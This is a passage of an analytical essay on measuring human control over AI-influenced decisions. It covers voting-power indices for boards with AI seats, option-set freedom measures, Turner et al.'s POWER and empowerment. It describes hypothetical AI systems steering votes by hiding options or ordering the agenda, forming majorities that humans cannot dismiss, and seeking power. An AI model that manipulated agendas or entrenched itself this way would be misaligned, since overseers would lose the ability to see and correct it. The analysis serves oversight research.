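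The table gives the figures for each number of AI seats. The last column assumes that the humans all vote the same way and that each AI decides its vote by tossing a fair coin.

| AI seats | Minimal winning coalitions with an AI | Penrose–Banzhaf index of each human | How often the humans together are decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 0.375 | 100% |
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.375 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 0.375 | 100% |
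| 3 | 10 of 10 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.375 | 37.5% |

Each remaining human's index stays the same as the five-member board goes from all human to almost entirely AI, because each human still has one vote among five and the formula doesn't depend on whether the other four members are people. Asking the remaining humans how often their vote mattered would therefore not reveal the change.

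The number of coalitions that include an AI has the opposite problem, because it rises quickly while the humans together can still win any vote and stops rising just when they no longer can. Someone monitoring this board would do better to check whether any winning coalition is entirely human.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. Suppose the board with three AIs adopts a rule that every majority must include a human. The AIs can no longer act alone, and the two humans can block them by voting together, but the humans still need an AI's vote to pass anything.

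### What acting together requires

On a board of three humans and two AIs that decides by majority vote, the humans have complete control only if all three agree. If each human votes by coin toss, they agree in 2 of 8 cases. If the two AIs always vote the same way, they decide the result in the other 6 cases, or 75% of the time, because they need only one human on their side. Each human's chance of being decisive is then 25%, down from 37.5% when all five members vote independently, although the rules and seats are the same.

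To use their majority, the three humans need to learn one another's preferences before the vote and agree on one position, even though some of them may prefer another. All three then have to vote for it. One defector would give the AIs a majority, so the AIs would only have to persuade the least committed human.

Three people can reach agreement in a single conversation, but an electorate needs parties, newspapers and repeated elections to do anything similar. The claim that humanity could still overrule its AI systems if everyone agreed is therefore little reassurance unless people have some way to agree in time.

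*From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) similarly distinguishes each country's power in the EU Council from the Council's capability to act, and assesses both. The distinction matters because shares of power can stay the same while the ability to act changes. Six countries with equal votes each have a Shapley–Shubik index of one-sixth whether a proposal needs four votes or all six. If four votes are enough, 22 of the 64 possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, but under unanimity only one does.

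*Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) reports that changing the thresholds in today's Council could raise the share of winning coalitions from 13.2% to 20.8% without changing any country's voting power index by more than 3.5% of its value. Similarly, if humans kept all the votes but became unable to agree on anything, an index that always adds up to 100% would not register the change.

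Human board members also don't always vote independently. If one of the three humans approves whatever the AIs recommend, the board works as if it had three AI members. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns governments against confusing human presence with human judgment. He reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI tools that gave direct answers and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

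Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is the easiest to collect but hard to interpret, because people rarely override an AI they trust blindly or one that keeps giving them what they want.

### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end point for the erosion of human control, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Voting theorists have studied this structure in other settings. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), for instance, covers the case in which a coalition wins exactly when it contains a particular group. If that group has only one member, that member is a dictator, like the shareholder with 51%.

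A voting system can have a single minimal coalition without anyone having lost control to AI. Changes to the 1957 treaty that founded the Community required unanimity, so the only coalition that could approve them was all six countries, and each country had a veto. The end state is alarming if the coalition consists of AI systems, as Boudreaux describes it, so any warning based on the structure also has to consider who is in the coalition.

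Boudreaux and Moon both warn about the loss of skills, and Boudreaux gives two other reasons why people might not be able to leave this state. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated.

While the five-seat board has two AI members, its three humans can pass a motion to remove them. Once there are three AI members, a motion to give a seat back to a human needs at least one AI vote. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies voting rules that also decide votes on their own replacement, and calls a rule *self-maintaining* if no other rule could replace it in this way. If someone outside the board, such as the shareholders or a court, can dismiss its members, they can end the AI majority without an AI vote, but a whole society has fewer outsiders who could do this.

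### Setting the agenda

An AI can also steer a board without having a seat on it. Suppose three humans have to choose between projects 1, 2 and 3, and rank them like this:

| Member | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
| Ben | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 1 |
| Carla | Project 3 | Project 1 | Project 2 |

An AI assistant has no vote, but it splits the choice into two rounds and picks which two projects compete first. If it starts with project 1 against project 2, Anna and Carla choose project 1. In the next round, Ben and Carla prefer project 3 to project 1, so project 3 wins. The assistant could instead get project 1 chosen by starting with 2 against 3, or project 2 by starting with 1 against 3. If the members vote for the project they prefer in each round, the project that enters last always wins.

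Only humans vote in this example, so every minimal winning coalition consists entirely of humans. Each member's vote is decisive in half of the possible combinations of votes. The humans therefore have complete control as measured by votes, even though the AI picked the result.

The trick works only when the members disagree in a particular way. If two members had the same favourite, that option would win whatever the order of the votes. Members who know one another's preferences can also vote tactically or insist on a different order.

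Leaving options out is simpler and works even when everyone agrees. If all three members like project 3 best and project 1 second best, an assistant that shows them only projects 1 and 2 will get a unanimous vote for project 1. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways because people don't miss options they have never heard of.

A count of coalitions can include the assistant by treating it as a member with a veto, like the regulator in the fund example. If no proposal can reach the board without it, every winning coalition consists of the assistant and at least two humans. This captures its ability to keep projects out, but not its ability to choose the order of the votes.

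It also requires someone to know that the assistant is filtering the options. The minutes would record a free vote between two projects, and a researcher could discover the filtering only by finding out what else the board could have funded.

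## The size and value of the option set

If an AI assistant hides one of three projects from a board, every member still has a vote, but the board has a smaller *option set*, the set of outcomes it can bring about from its current position.

Economists usually judge a choice by what the person ends up with, without considering the alternatives. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society thinks it unsuitable for women and has removed it from her choices. Foster argues that losing this option could matter even if Jill had wanted to teach all along.

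If alternatives matter, we need some way to compare one option set with another. The simplest is to count the options.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting follows from three axioms that sound harmless:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either of those options alone.
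3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks sets by how many options they contain. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive".

The proof starts with four options, a, b, c and d. By axiom 1, {a} ties with {b}. Adding c to both preserves the tie by axiom 3, so {a, c} ties with {b, c}. {c} also ties with {d}, and adding b to both shows that {b, c} ties with {b, d}. So {a, c} ties with {b, d}, although the two sets have no options in common. The same steps work for sets of three or more, so all sets of equal size tie. Axiom 2 then ranks bigger sets above smaller ones. For example, {c, e} beats {c}, so {a, c, e} beats {a, c} and therefore every other set of two.

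Foster tests how much each axiom contributes by weakening it. If we require only that adding options never reduces freedom, the only possible rankings are counting and one in which all sets tie. If we also let axiom 3 cover adding options but not removing them, we get rankings that count up to some limit and then stop. With a limit of three, a choice of four projects offers no more freedom than a choice of three. Since all these rankings either compare sets by their number of options or treat them as tied, Foster concludes that axiom 1 is responsible for the result. Axiom 1 treats all single options as equal, which leaves only the number of options to distinguish one set from another.

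In the fund example, the obedient manager gives the owner four options and the fixed manager gives the owner one. The scrambled manager also gives four, because some instruction leads to each project. The noisy manager is harder to score because each instruction could lead to any of the four projects, so the owner can't guarantee any of them. Pattanaik and Xu assume that people completely control which option they get, and Foster reports an objection to this assumption by the economist Walter Bossert that applies here.

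### Near-duplicates and bad options

Suppose the fund can pay for a hospital, a school built by firm A, or an identical school built by firm B. By axiom 1, having only the hospital offers as much freedom as having only firm A's school. By axiom 3, the two option sets remain equal if we add firm B's school to each. A choice between a hospital and a school would then offer exactly as much freedom as a choice between two builders of the same school, which is hard to believe.

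Pattanaik and Xu acknowledged this problem in a passage that Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) quotes in *Freedom of choice*, where they admit that the main failure of the third axiom is that it ignores how similar the options are. The failure is particularly awkward if an AI manager chooses which options to offer. If the manager offered the owner 500 copies of the school in different colours, they would count as 500 options by this measure.

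The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that counting also ignores how good the options are. In one of his examples, which Foster uses, one set contains "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" options and another contains "bad", "awful" and "dismal" ones. Counting ranks the two sets equally because each has three options.

A defender of counting can reply that freedom and welfare are different. Someone who must choose among three awful jobs is badly off but still has a choice, and we can separately record how bad the jobs are. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a set offers some of that value whenever rational people may differ about which option is best. Three awful jobs could meet this condition, because rational people may disagree about which is least awful.

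The reply doesn't help with options that nobody would take. A fund owner who can build a hospital or burn the money has two options, and so does one who can build a hospital or a school. It seems perverse to say that they have equal freedom. Any plausible measure therefore has to use some information about what the options are like.

### Counting variety and quality

Klemisch-Ahlert deals with near-duplicates by measuring the range of the options instead of their number. She treats each option as a point in space, with one dimension for each measurable characteristic. The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest region that contains all its points and has no dents or holes. For points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In her ranking, a new option increases freedom only if it lies outside the hull of the existing ones.

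For example, we could describe each project by how many hospital beds and school places it provides. If the owner can already choose between a project with only 100 beds and one with only 400 school places, a project with 50 beds and 200 school places adds nothing, because it lies halfway between them. A project with 80 beds and 300 school places does add something, because no mixture of the original two provides that much of both.

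She uses the hull partly because people often choose repeatedly. An owner who alternates between the hospital and the school gets 50 beds and 200 places per round on average, so a project that provides exactly this mixture is not really new. This reason does not apply if the owner chooses only once, since one choice cannot produce an average.

The repair also doesn't fully solve the problem of near-duplicates. A school with 401 places lies outside the old range, so adding it counts as an increase in freedom, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. Nor does the repair answer Sen's objection. Klemisch-Ahlert assumes that freedom stays the same if we shift every option by the same amount. If all the projects also closed an existing hospital with 500 beds, the owner would count as having just as much freedom as before.

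She considers accounting for quality by giving each option a weight and adding up the weights. An option that provides good nutrition and basic liberties would then count for more than one that involves starvation and repression. This helps when the sets are small. But if the good option has a weight of 9 and each bad one has a weight of 1, ten slightly different bad options still outweigh the good one.

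Economists usually value a set of options by its best member alone. One great option then beats any number of bad ones, and duplicates add nothing. But worse alternatives add nothing either. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, point out that people who care only about what they end up with, and who prefer x to y, will be indifferent between having x alone and being able to choose x or y. By this measure, if Jill prefers engineering, she loses nothing when it is the only career her society allows. Similarly, an owner who wants project 1 gets the maximum score under the fixed manager, which would have funded project 1 anyway.

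Some rankings combine number and quality. For instance, one ranking says that a set offers more freedom than another only if it has more options and a better best option. Another uses the number of options to break ties between sets whose best options are equally good. Foster discusses several such combinations but thinks they look ad hoc without an explanation of why options that nobody chooses should have value.

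### Not knowing what you will want

One explanation is that people may not yet know what they will want. Foster traces the idea to the economist David Kreps, who studied why people prefer to keep their options open. If Jill can't tell whether she will prefer teaching or engineering, she has a reason to want both available, even though she will take only one. Barberà and colleagues note that a spare option also helps if the favourite becomes unavailable before it is time to choose.

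The economist Kenneth Arrow turned this into a measure, which Foster sets out. List the tastes a person might turn out to have, numbered 1 to m. Let pⱼ be the probability of taste j, and uⱼ(a) the value of option a to someone with that taste. The value of an option set A is then

U(A) = p₁ × max u₁(a) + p₂ × max u₂(a) + … + pₘ × max uₘ(a)

where each maximum is over the options a in A. For each possible taste, we find the best option in the set, and then we average over tastes.

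Foster illustrates the measure with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fighting, and on others she wants fighting and no dancing. Each mood has a probability of one half, and three of the films have these values for her:

| Film | Value on a dancing night | Value on a fighting night |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −3 | 3 |

Each film alone is worth 0 on average. With both W and Z, she can watch W on dancing nights and Z on fighting nights, so the pair is worth (5 + 3) / 2 = 4. Having W and Y is worth (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5. Adding Y to W and Z leaves the value at 4, because she would never pick Y if she had the other two. The number of options matters only to the extent that she would choose different films in different moods.

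The calculation works only if Kamala chooses after she learns her mood. If she has to pick the film a week earlier, the best she can do with any set is 0, even though the same films are available. Christiano's "flexible influence" depends on the same condition. If a fund manager offered the owner four projects but asked only once, years before the money was due, and then refused to change the instruction, the owner would have very little flexibility.

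Arrow's measure also requires numbers that may be hard to justify. If we double all the values for dancing nights, the value of film W alone goes from 0 to 2.5 and that of film Z alone goes from 0 to −1.5, although Kamala still prefers the same films in the same moods. Foster's alternative doesn't require probabilities or a common scale. It ranks one set at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every possible taste. By this standard, W and Z together rank above Y, but W alone and Z alone can't be compared. Arrow accepted the extra assumptions because he thought a concept of freedom was useful in practice only if it could compare any two sets.

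Counting options is a special case of Arrow's measure. Suppose that every preference order is equally likely, and that an option scores one point for each option it beats or ties with, including itself. Foster shows that Arrow's measure then ranks sets by how many options they have. With four projects in total, a set of one is worth 2.5 points on average, a set of two 3.33, a set of three 3.75 and the full set 4. Counting is therefore the right method for someone who has no idea what the chooser might want, but we usually know something about what people want.

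### From tastes to POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) arrives at a similar formula from the study of AI. Some researchers had argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, while others thought this view just projected human instincts onto machines. To make the claim precise, Turner and colleagues defined power mathematically, starting from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

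They represent a goal by a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state of the world according to how good it is, for that goal, to be there for one step. Their measure, written POWER in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the state the agent is in now.
- γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its face value.
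- R(s) is the reward for being in the current state.
- V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect, starting from s, if it followed the best possible policy for the reward function R.
- E is the average over reward functions, weighted by the probability of each.

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control which state it is already in. Without the subtraction, a passenger on a sinking ship would get a higher score for enjoying dinner.

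The fraction in front, (1 − γ) / γ, turns the total reward into an average per step. Rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ). This sum is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, so without the fraction the total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

POWER has the same form as Arrow's measure. To compute either, we find the best the agent could do for each goal it might have, then average the results. Arrow's agent chooses one option from a set, while POWER's agent chooses a policy, whose value depends on how much time it leads the agent to spend in each state.

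Because POWER is calculated over policies, it can differ even when the agent can reach the same outcomes. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. If the rewards of the two states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which is about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. If the agent could also stay in the neighbouring state, POWER would be 2/3, or about 0.67. The agent can reach the same two states in both cases, but in the first it can collect the neighbouring state's reward only every other step.

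### POWER for the five managers

To compute POWER for the fund, we give each of the four projects a value to the owner, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The owner sends one instruction, the manager funds a project, and the owner then receives that project's value at every later step. The weights on those steps add to γ / (1 − γ), which the fraction in the formula cancels. POWER is therefore the average value of the project the owner gets by sending the best instruction, whatever the discount factor.

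Under the obedient manager, the owner gets the best of the four projects. The probability that all four values are below x is x⁴, so the highest value is 4/5 on average. In general, the best of n such values averages n / (n + 1), so one project gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4.

The fixed manager always funds project 1. Its value is 0.50 on average, and the owner can't do anything to improve on that.

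For the noisy manager, we also need the value of the other projects. The four values add up to 2 on average, and the best accounts for 0.8, so the remaining three average 0.4 each. An owner who asks for the best project gets it with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The owner's expected value is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.68.

The scrambled manager scores 0.80, the same as the obedient one, because every project is still available through some instruction.

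The anticipating manager doesn't fit the formula, which applies only if the world responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. If we fix the manager's conclusion about what the owner wants, every instruction leads to the same project and POWER is 0.50. If we let that conclusion change with the owner's goal, the owner always gets their favourite project and POWER is 0.80.

| Manager | Human holdings | Number of projects the owner can secure | POWER |
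|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 90% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Fixed | 90% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Noisy | 90% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Scrambled | 90% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Anticipating | 90% | 1 | 0.50 or 0.80 |

In this example, a score of 0.50 means the owner has no control. The owner gets 0.50 from the fixed manager only because a random project is worth that much on average. Being able to choose gains the owner a further 0.30 with the obedient manager and 0.18 with the noisy one. The noisy manager preserves 60% of the gain, which matches its score of 0.6 on Dahl's measure.

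The scores also depend on who chooses. Foster points out that valuing a set by its best member makes sense only if the person can pick that member. If one of our four projects is picked at random, the owner gets 0.50 on average. If an enemy picks, the owner gets the worst project, which averages 0.20. With nine projects, the averages are 0.90 if the owner picks, 0.50 if the pick is random and 0.10 if an enemy picks. A longer list of projects therefore helps the owner only if the manager follows the owner's instructions.

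### How good the outcomes are

POWER avoids Sen's objection because bad options contribute little to it. For the same reason, it doesn't measure control alone. Suppose a fixed manager always funds one project, worth between 0.9 and 1 to the owner, while an obedient manager lets the owner choose among four projects worth between 0 and 0.1 each. If the values are uniformly distributed, POWER is 0.95 under the fixed manager and 0.08 under the obedient one. Most owners would sensibly prefer the fixed manager, even though they can affect the outcome only under the obedient one.

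We can separate the two by measuring how much better the owner does when they choose an instruction after learning their goal than when they must commit to one beforehand. The gain is zero under this fixed manager. Under this obedient manager, any single project is worth 0.05 on average, so the gain is 0.03. The owner does have control in this case, but the gain is small because what they control matters little.

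Which figure is more useful depends on what we are worried about. If an AI system made people richer while taking decisions away from them, their gain from choosing would fall, but their POWER could still rise. Someone who wanted to know whether people were still in charge would therefore need to look at the gain from choosing. A single published score would hide the difference between the two figures.

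### Which goals to average over

POWER can change completely when the probabilities of the goals change. If the only possible goal is to be in one particular state, the agent has the most POWER when it is in that state and can stay there. Turner and colleagues note that this holds even for a state in which the agent is permanently shut down.

They get around the problem by comparing states across many sets of goals. They start with any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way to reshuffle which state gets which reward. If one state offers a copy of everything another state offers, plus more, then the reshuffled versions that give it more POWER than the other state are at least as numerous as those that give it less. They can therefore claim that keeping options open usually increases POWER without knowing the agent's actual goal.

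The argument is stronger for unknown machines than for people. It gives equal weight to every reshuffling of rewards, and Turner and colleagues accept that some may be more likely than others. We know in advance that nearly everyone would rather be fed than starve, so we have little reason to give equal weight to a version of human goals with those two rewards swapped.

Independent rewards also bring back the problem of near-duplicates. If two of the four projects are identical schools, the owner must value them equally, so the expected value of the best project is the same as with three projects, 0.75. If we draw a separate value for each school, we get 0.80. With 500 copies of one school, separate draws give 500/501, when the right answer is 0.50. The formula allows similar states to have similar rewards, but someone has to decide which states are similar.

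With independent uniform values, POWER ranks one-off choices the same way as counting the options, since its score, n / (n + 1), always rises with the number of options, n. The scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 for one to four projects are one-fifth of those that Arrow's measure gives when every order of preference is equally likely. POWER uses more sophisticated mathematics than Pattanaik and Xu's measure, but it can do better than counting only if we supply information about what people might want.

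An average can also hide how many goals benefit. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a route to three final destinations or a more direct route to only two of them. The first route leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but each destination is equally likely to be the best, so the second route is better in two cases out of three. People could similarly gain POWER from a change that leaves most of them worse off, given the goals they turn out to have.

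Information-based measures, such as empowerment, do not require choosing a set of goals. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) nevertheless thinks POWER seems the better way to quantify an agent's power.

### Assuming the best move

The scrambled manager gets the maximum score because V\* is the value of the best possible policy. The formula therefore assumes the owner will ask for project 2 to get project 3, although nobody has told them about the shift.

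Turner and colleagues discuss the same difficulty using the example of a lottery. Some ticket will win and nothing stops you from buying it, so at least one policy available to you wins. It would still be odd to say that you have the power to win.

They therefore offer a second version of POWER, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal instead of the best possible one. Their example has five final states and an enormous number of actions. Three of the final states are easy to find, but only a single action leads to each of the other two. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 0.50. Once it has learned how to reach the three easy states, it scores 0.75, and if it learned how to reach all five, it would score 5/6, or about 0.83. The environment doesn't change, so the agent gains power only by learning.

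In this version, an owner who doesn't know about the scrambled manager's shift never gets their favourite project, and the one they do get is worth 0.40 on average. That is less than the 0.50 they would get under the fixed manager, and less than they would get by sending a random number. The scrambled manager is either as good as the obedient one or the worst of the three, depending on what we assume the owner knows.

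Turner and colleagues' example also shows that more options can mean less usable power. The agent must choose between a branch with two final states that are easy to reach and a branch with one easy state and the two that are almost impossible to find. The second branch has more POWER in the original sense, but an agent that can't find the hidden actions does better with the first. Similarly, people might have more control over a system with ten settings that they understand than over one with ten thousand that they don't.

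The second version requires us to know what people would do in pursuit of each goal, including goals they don't currently have, while the original requires only a model of the environment. The original is best read as an upper limit on what people could achieve, because it assumes they understand everything about the AI systems around them. If this limit is falling, people are losing options that no amount of education would restore. A limit that stays high is much weaker evidence that people are still in control, because they may not understand those systems well enough to reach it.

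Turner and colleagues note that agents in the real world usually can't observe everything relevant, that trained AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's thesis extends the power-seeking theorems to a wide range of other decision procedures. This makes the theorems more relevant to real AI systems, but it doesn't measure how well a particular human can use the options they have.

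The definition also covers only one agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when an agent seeking POWER will tend to take power from others. A rise in an AI system's POWER is therefore not, by itself, evidence that humans have lost any.

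## Empowerment: how much information actions carry into the future

POWER depends on a list of goals and their probabilities, which someone has to supply. *Empowerment* is an attempt to measure influence without specifying goals. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the future.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment as a theory about animals and robots. They wanted one quantity that could explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money. They proposed that sugar, status and money all bring more options. In a later review, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

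Klyubin and colleagues first considered counting the actions an agent can take. In the board game Othello, for example, players with more available moves do better on average. But two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results at different times. They handled both problems with information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study messages sent over unreliable lines.

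### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose you want to know which project the fund's manager has chosen. The *entropy* of the choice, written H, is how much you would learn on average by finding out. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Four equally likely projects have an entropy of 2 bits. A project that you already know has an entropy of 0.

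*Mutual information* is how much of this uncertainty disappears, on average, when you learn something else. Let A be the owner's instruction and S the project that gets the money. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the project that remains once you know the instruction.

We can calculate this for the noisy manager, which funds the requested project with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the owner sends each instruction equally often. Each project then gets the money a quarter of the time, so H(S) is 2 bits. If you know the instruction, the remaining uncertainty is

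−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

The instruction therefore carries 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits of information about the project.

Mutual information also depends on the sender's habits. If the owner always asks for project 1, the obedient manager always funds project 1, and the mutual information is zero because there is nothing left to learn. Engineers describe the line itself by its *channel capacity*, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing signals could produce.

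Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses after the last action, and the maximum is over every way the agent could assign probabilities to the sequences. In this definition, the agent has "free will" and can pick any sequence. This makes empowerment a causal measure, whereas mutual information alone is symmetric and would be the same if the project determined the instruction.

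### Empowerment for the five managers

If every action has one certain result, empowerment simplifies to log₂ of the number of different results the agent can reach and tell apart, as Salge and colleagues show. The obedient manager gives the owner log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the fixed manager gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

With the noisy manager, the owner's instructions carry the most information when all four are sent equally often, because the manager treats them alike. The noisy manager's capacity is therefore the 0.64 bits calculated above. If we hold the owner's wish fixed, the anticipating manager scores zero, because no instruction then changes the project.

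| Manager | Human holdings | Uncertainty about the project | Uncertainty once the instruction is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 90% | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Fixed | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 90% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Scrambled | 90% | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Anticipating (wish held fixed) | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment handles the noisy manager better than counting options does, because it includes the influence of an owner who can't guarantee any project. But replacing the obedient manager with the noisy one reduces empowerment more than it reduces POWER. The owner keeps 60% of the gain from choosing under POWER, but only 32% of the bits. Capacity measures how much someone could communicate reliably by using the line many times, with repetition to correct errors. An owner who wants one hospital built this year has little use for that, and may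 care more about the 70% chance of getting it.

The scrambled manager again scores the same as the obedient one. If project 4 got the money, you know for certain that the owner asked for project 3. The owner wanted project 3 to get the money, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

Salge and colleagues can represent an agent's ignorance by averaging over the states that the agent can't distinguish. Suppose the manager picks a new random shift of zero, one, two or three places for each request. For any given shift, the owner has 2 bits of empowerment. If the owner never knows the shift, every instruction leads to each project with probability one quarter, and empowerment falls to zero. The averaging helps when the shift keeps changing, but it makes no difference when the shift is always the same, as it is for our scrambled manager. The owner then still has 2 bits of empowerment while getting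 the wrong project every year.

### Possible and actual influence

Empowerment describes what an agent could do, so an owner who leaves an obedient manager alone for a year still has 2 bits of empowerment. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, stress that empowerment is a property of the agent's connection to its environment, and that any particular policy may achieve less.

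*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead measures the lower figure, *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behavior. The paper averages this over the states the agent encounters.

Under the obedient manager, an owner who chooses all four projects equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment. An owner who asks for project 1 with probability 0.7 and each other project with probability 0.1 has 1.36 bits. An owner who always asks for project 1 has zero, although the manager would have funded any other project on request. Measuring power by effective empowerment is therefore an example of the exercise fallacy.

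Effective empowerment does have an advantage over empowerment itself, which is a maximum and so counts actions people would never think of. An AI agent that walks in circles in an open room has high empowerment but low effective empowerment, and its effective empowerment is a better guide to what it will get done.

Effective empowerment is also easier to estimate from records, but the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the anticipating manager's owner wants a different project each year and always asks for it. The instruction and the project will always match, so the records will give 2 bits of mutual information, even though the owner's wish determined both and the instruction had no effect on the project. Salge and colleagues warn that one has to rule out such common causes before treating observed data as a channel. The obvious test is to send a randomly chosen instruction and see whether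 the project follows it.

### What the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. They point out that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, and a neurosurgeon might notice, but you will never know that you control it if you never perceive the result.

Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that has a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see it, its empowerment is highest near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but can't see it, it can still affect the world in exactly the same ways, but its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box.

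Suppose the fund's owner sees only the yearly return, and that projects 1 and 2 always return 5% while projects 3 and 4 return 8%. Even under the obedient manager, the owner can then distinguish only two results and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the owner receives no report, they have zero.

Takahashi and Hayashi call this version observation empowerment and distinguish it from state empowerment, which includes effects the agent can't sense. Observation empowerment seems closer to control that people can use, since people can't correct their choices if they can't see the effects. But people can also have large effects they don't notice. A pension saver who has never read a fund report may still be deciding which companies get money, and state empowerment would include this. If people gained influence over systems that became harder to observe, state empowerment could rise while observation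 empowerment fell.

The choice of sensor also determines how near-duplicates count. A choice among 500 differently coloured copies of one school counts as log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, if the sensor registers colour, and 0 bits if it registers only the kind of building. Empowerment provides no rule for choosing the sensor, so someone has to judge which differences matter.

### How far ahead to look

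The number of steps, n, matters just as much. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 10 by 10 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach at most five squares, so its one-step empowerment is at most 2.32 bits. By this measure, an agent locked in a room where it can move only one step in each direction scores the same as one in an open field.

Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares to 5.52 bits in the best-connected ones, or about 11 to 46 reachable squares. With 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 squares from any starting point, so empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

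A short horizon can miss a trap that lies just beyond it, and a very long one can hide differences that matter in the meantime. In the maze, a square's five-step empowerment score is a fairly good guide to how close it is to the other squares. Salge and colleagues say nobody knows how generally this holds, and it clearly fails if the world is very different beyond the horizon.

Empowerment also depends on whether we measure only the outcome at the end of the period or everything that happens during it. Suppose the fund pays for one of four projects each year for three years. One manager follows a new instruction every year. Another follows the first instruction and then repeats that project, whatever the owner says later. With either manager, the owner can choose which project gets the money in the third year, so empowerment measured at the end is 2 bits. If we count whole histories, the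 first manager allows 4³ = 64, which is 6 bits, and the second allows only four, which is 2 bits.

The 2005 definition uses the final sensor reading, although Klyubin and colleagues mention that the sequence of readings could replace it. The sequence is the better choice here for someone concerned with Christiano's flexible influence, because the final reading would not show that the second manager had stopped listening after a year.

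### Why it is hard to compute

With five possible actions per step, there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, or 3,125 for five steps and about 95 trillion for twenty. If the world is deterministic, we only have to count the different results. If chance plays a part, we also need to find which probabilities to assign to the sequences to get the most information.

The standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*. It starts with all actions equally likely. For each action, it calculates d, which measures in bits how much that action's results differ from the average results. It then multiplies each action's probability by 2ᵈ and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It repeats the calculation and update until the probabilities stop changing.

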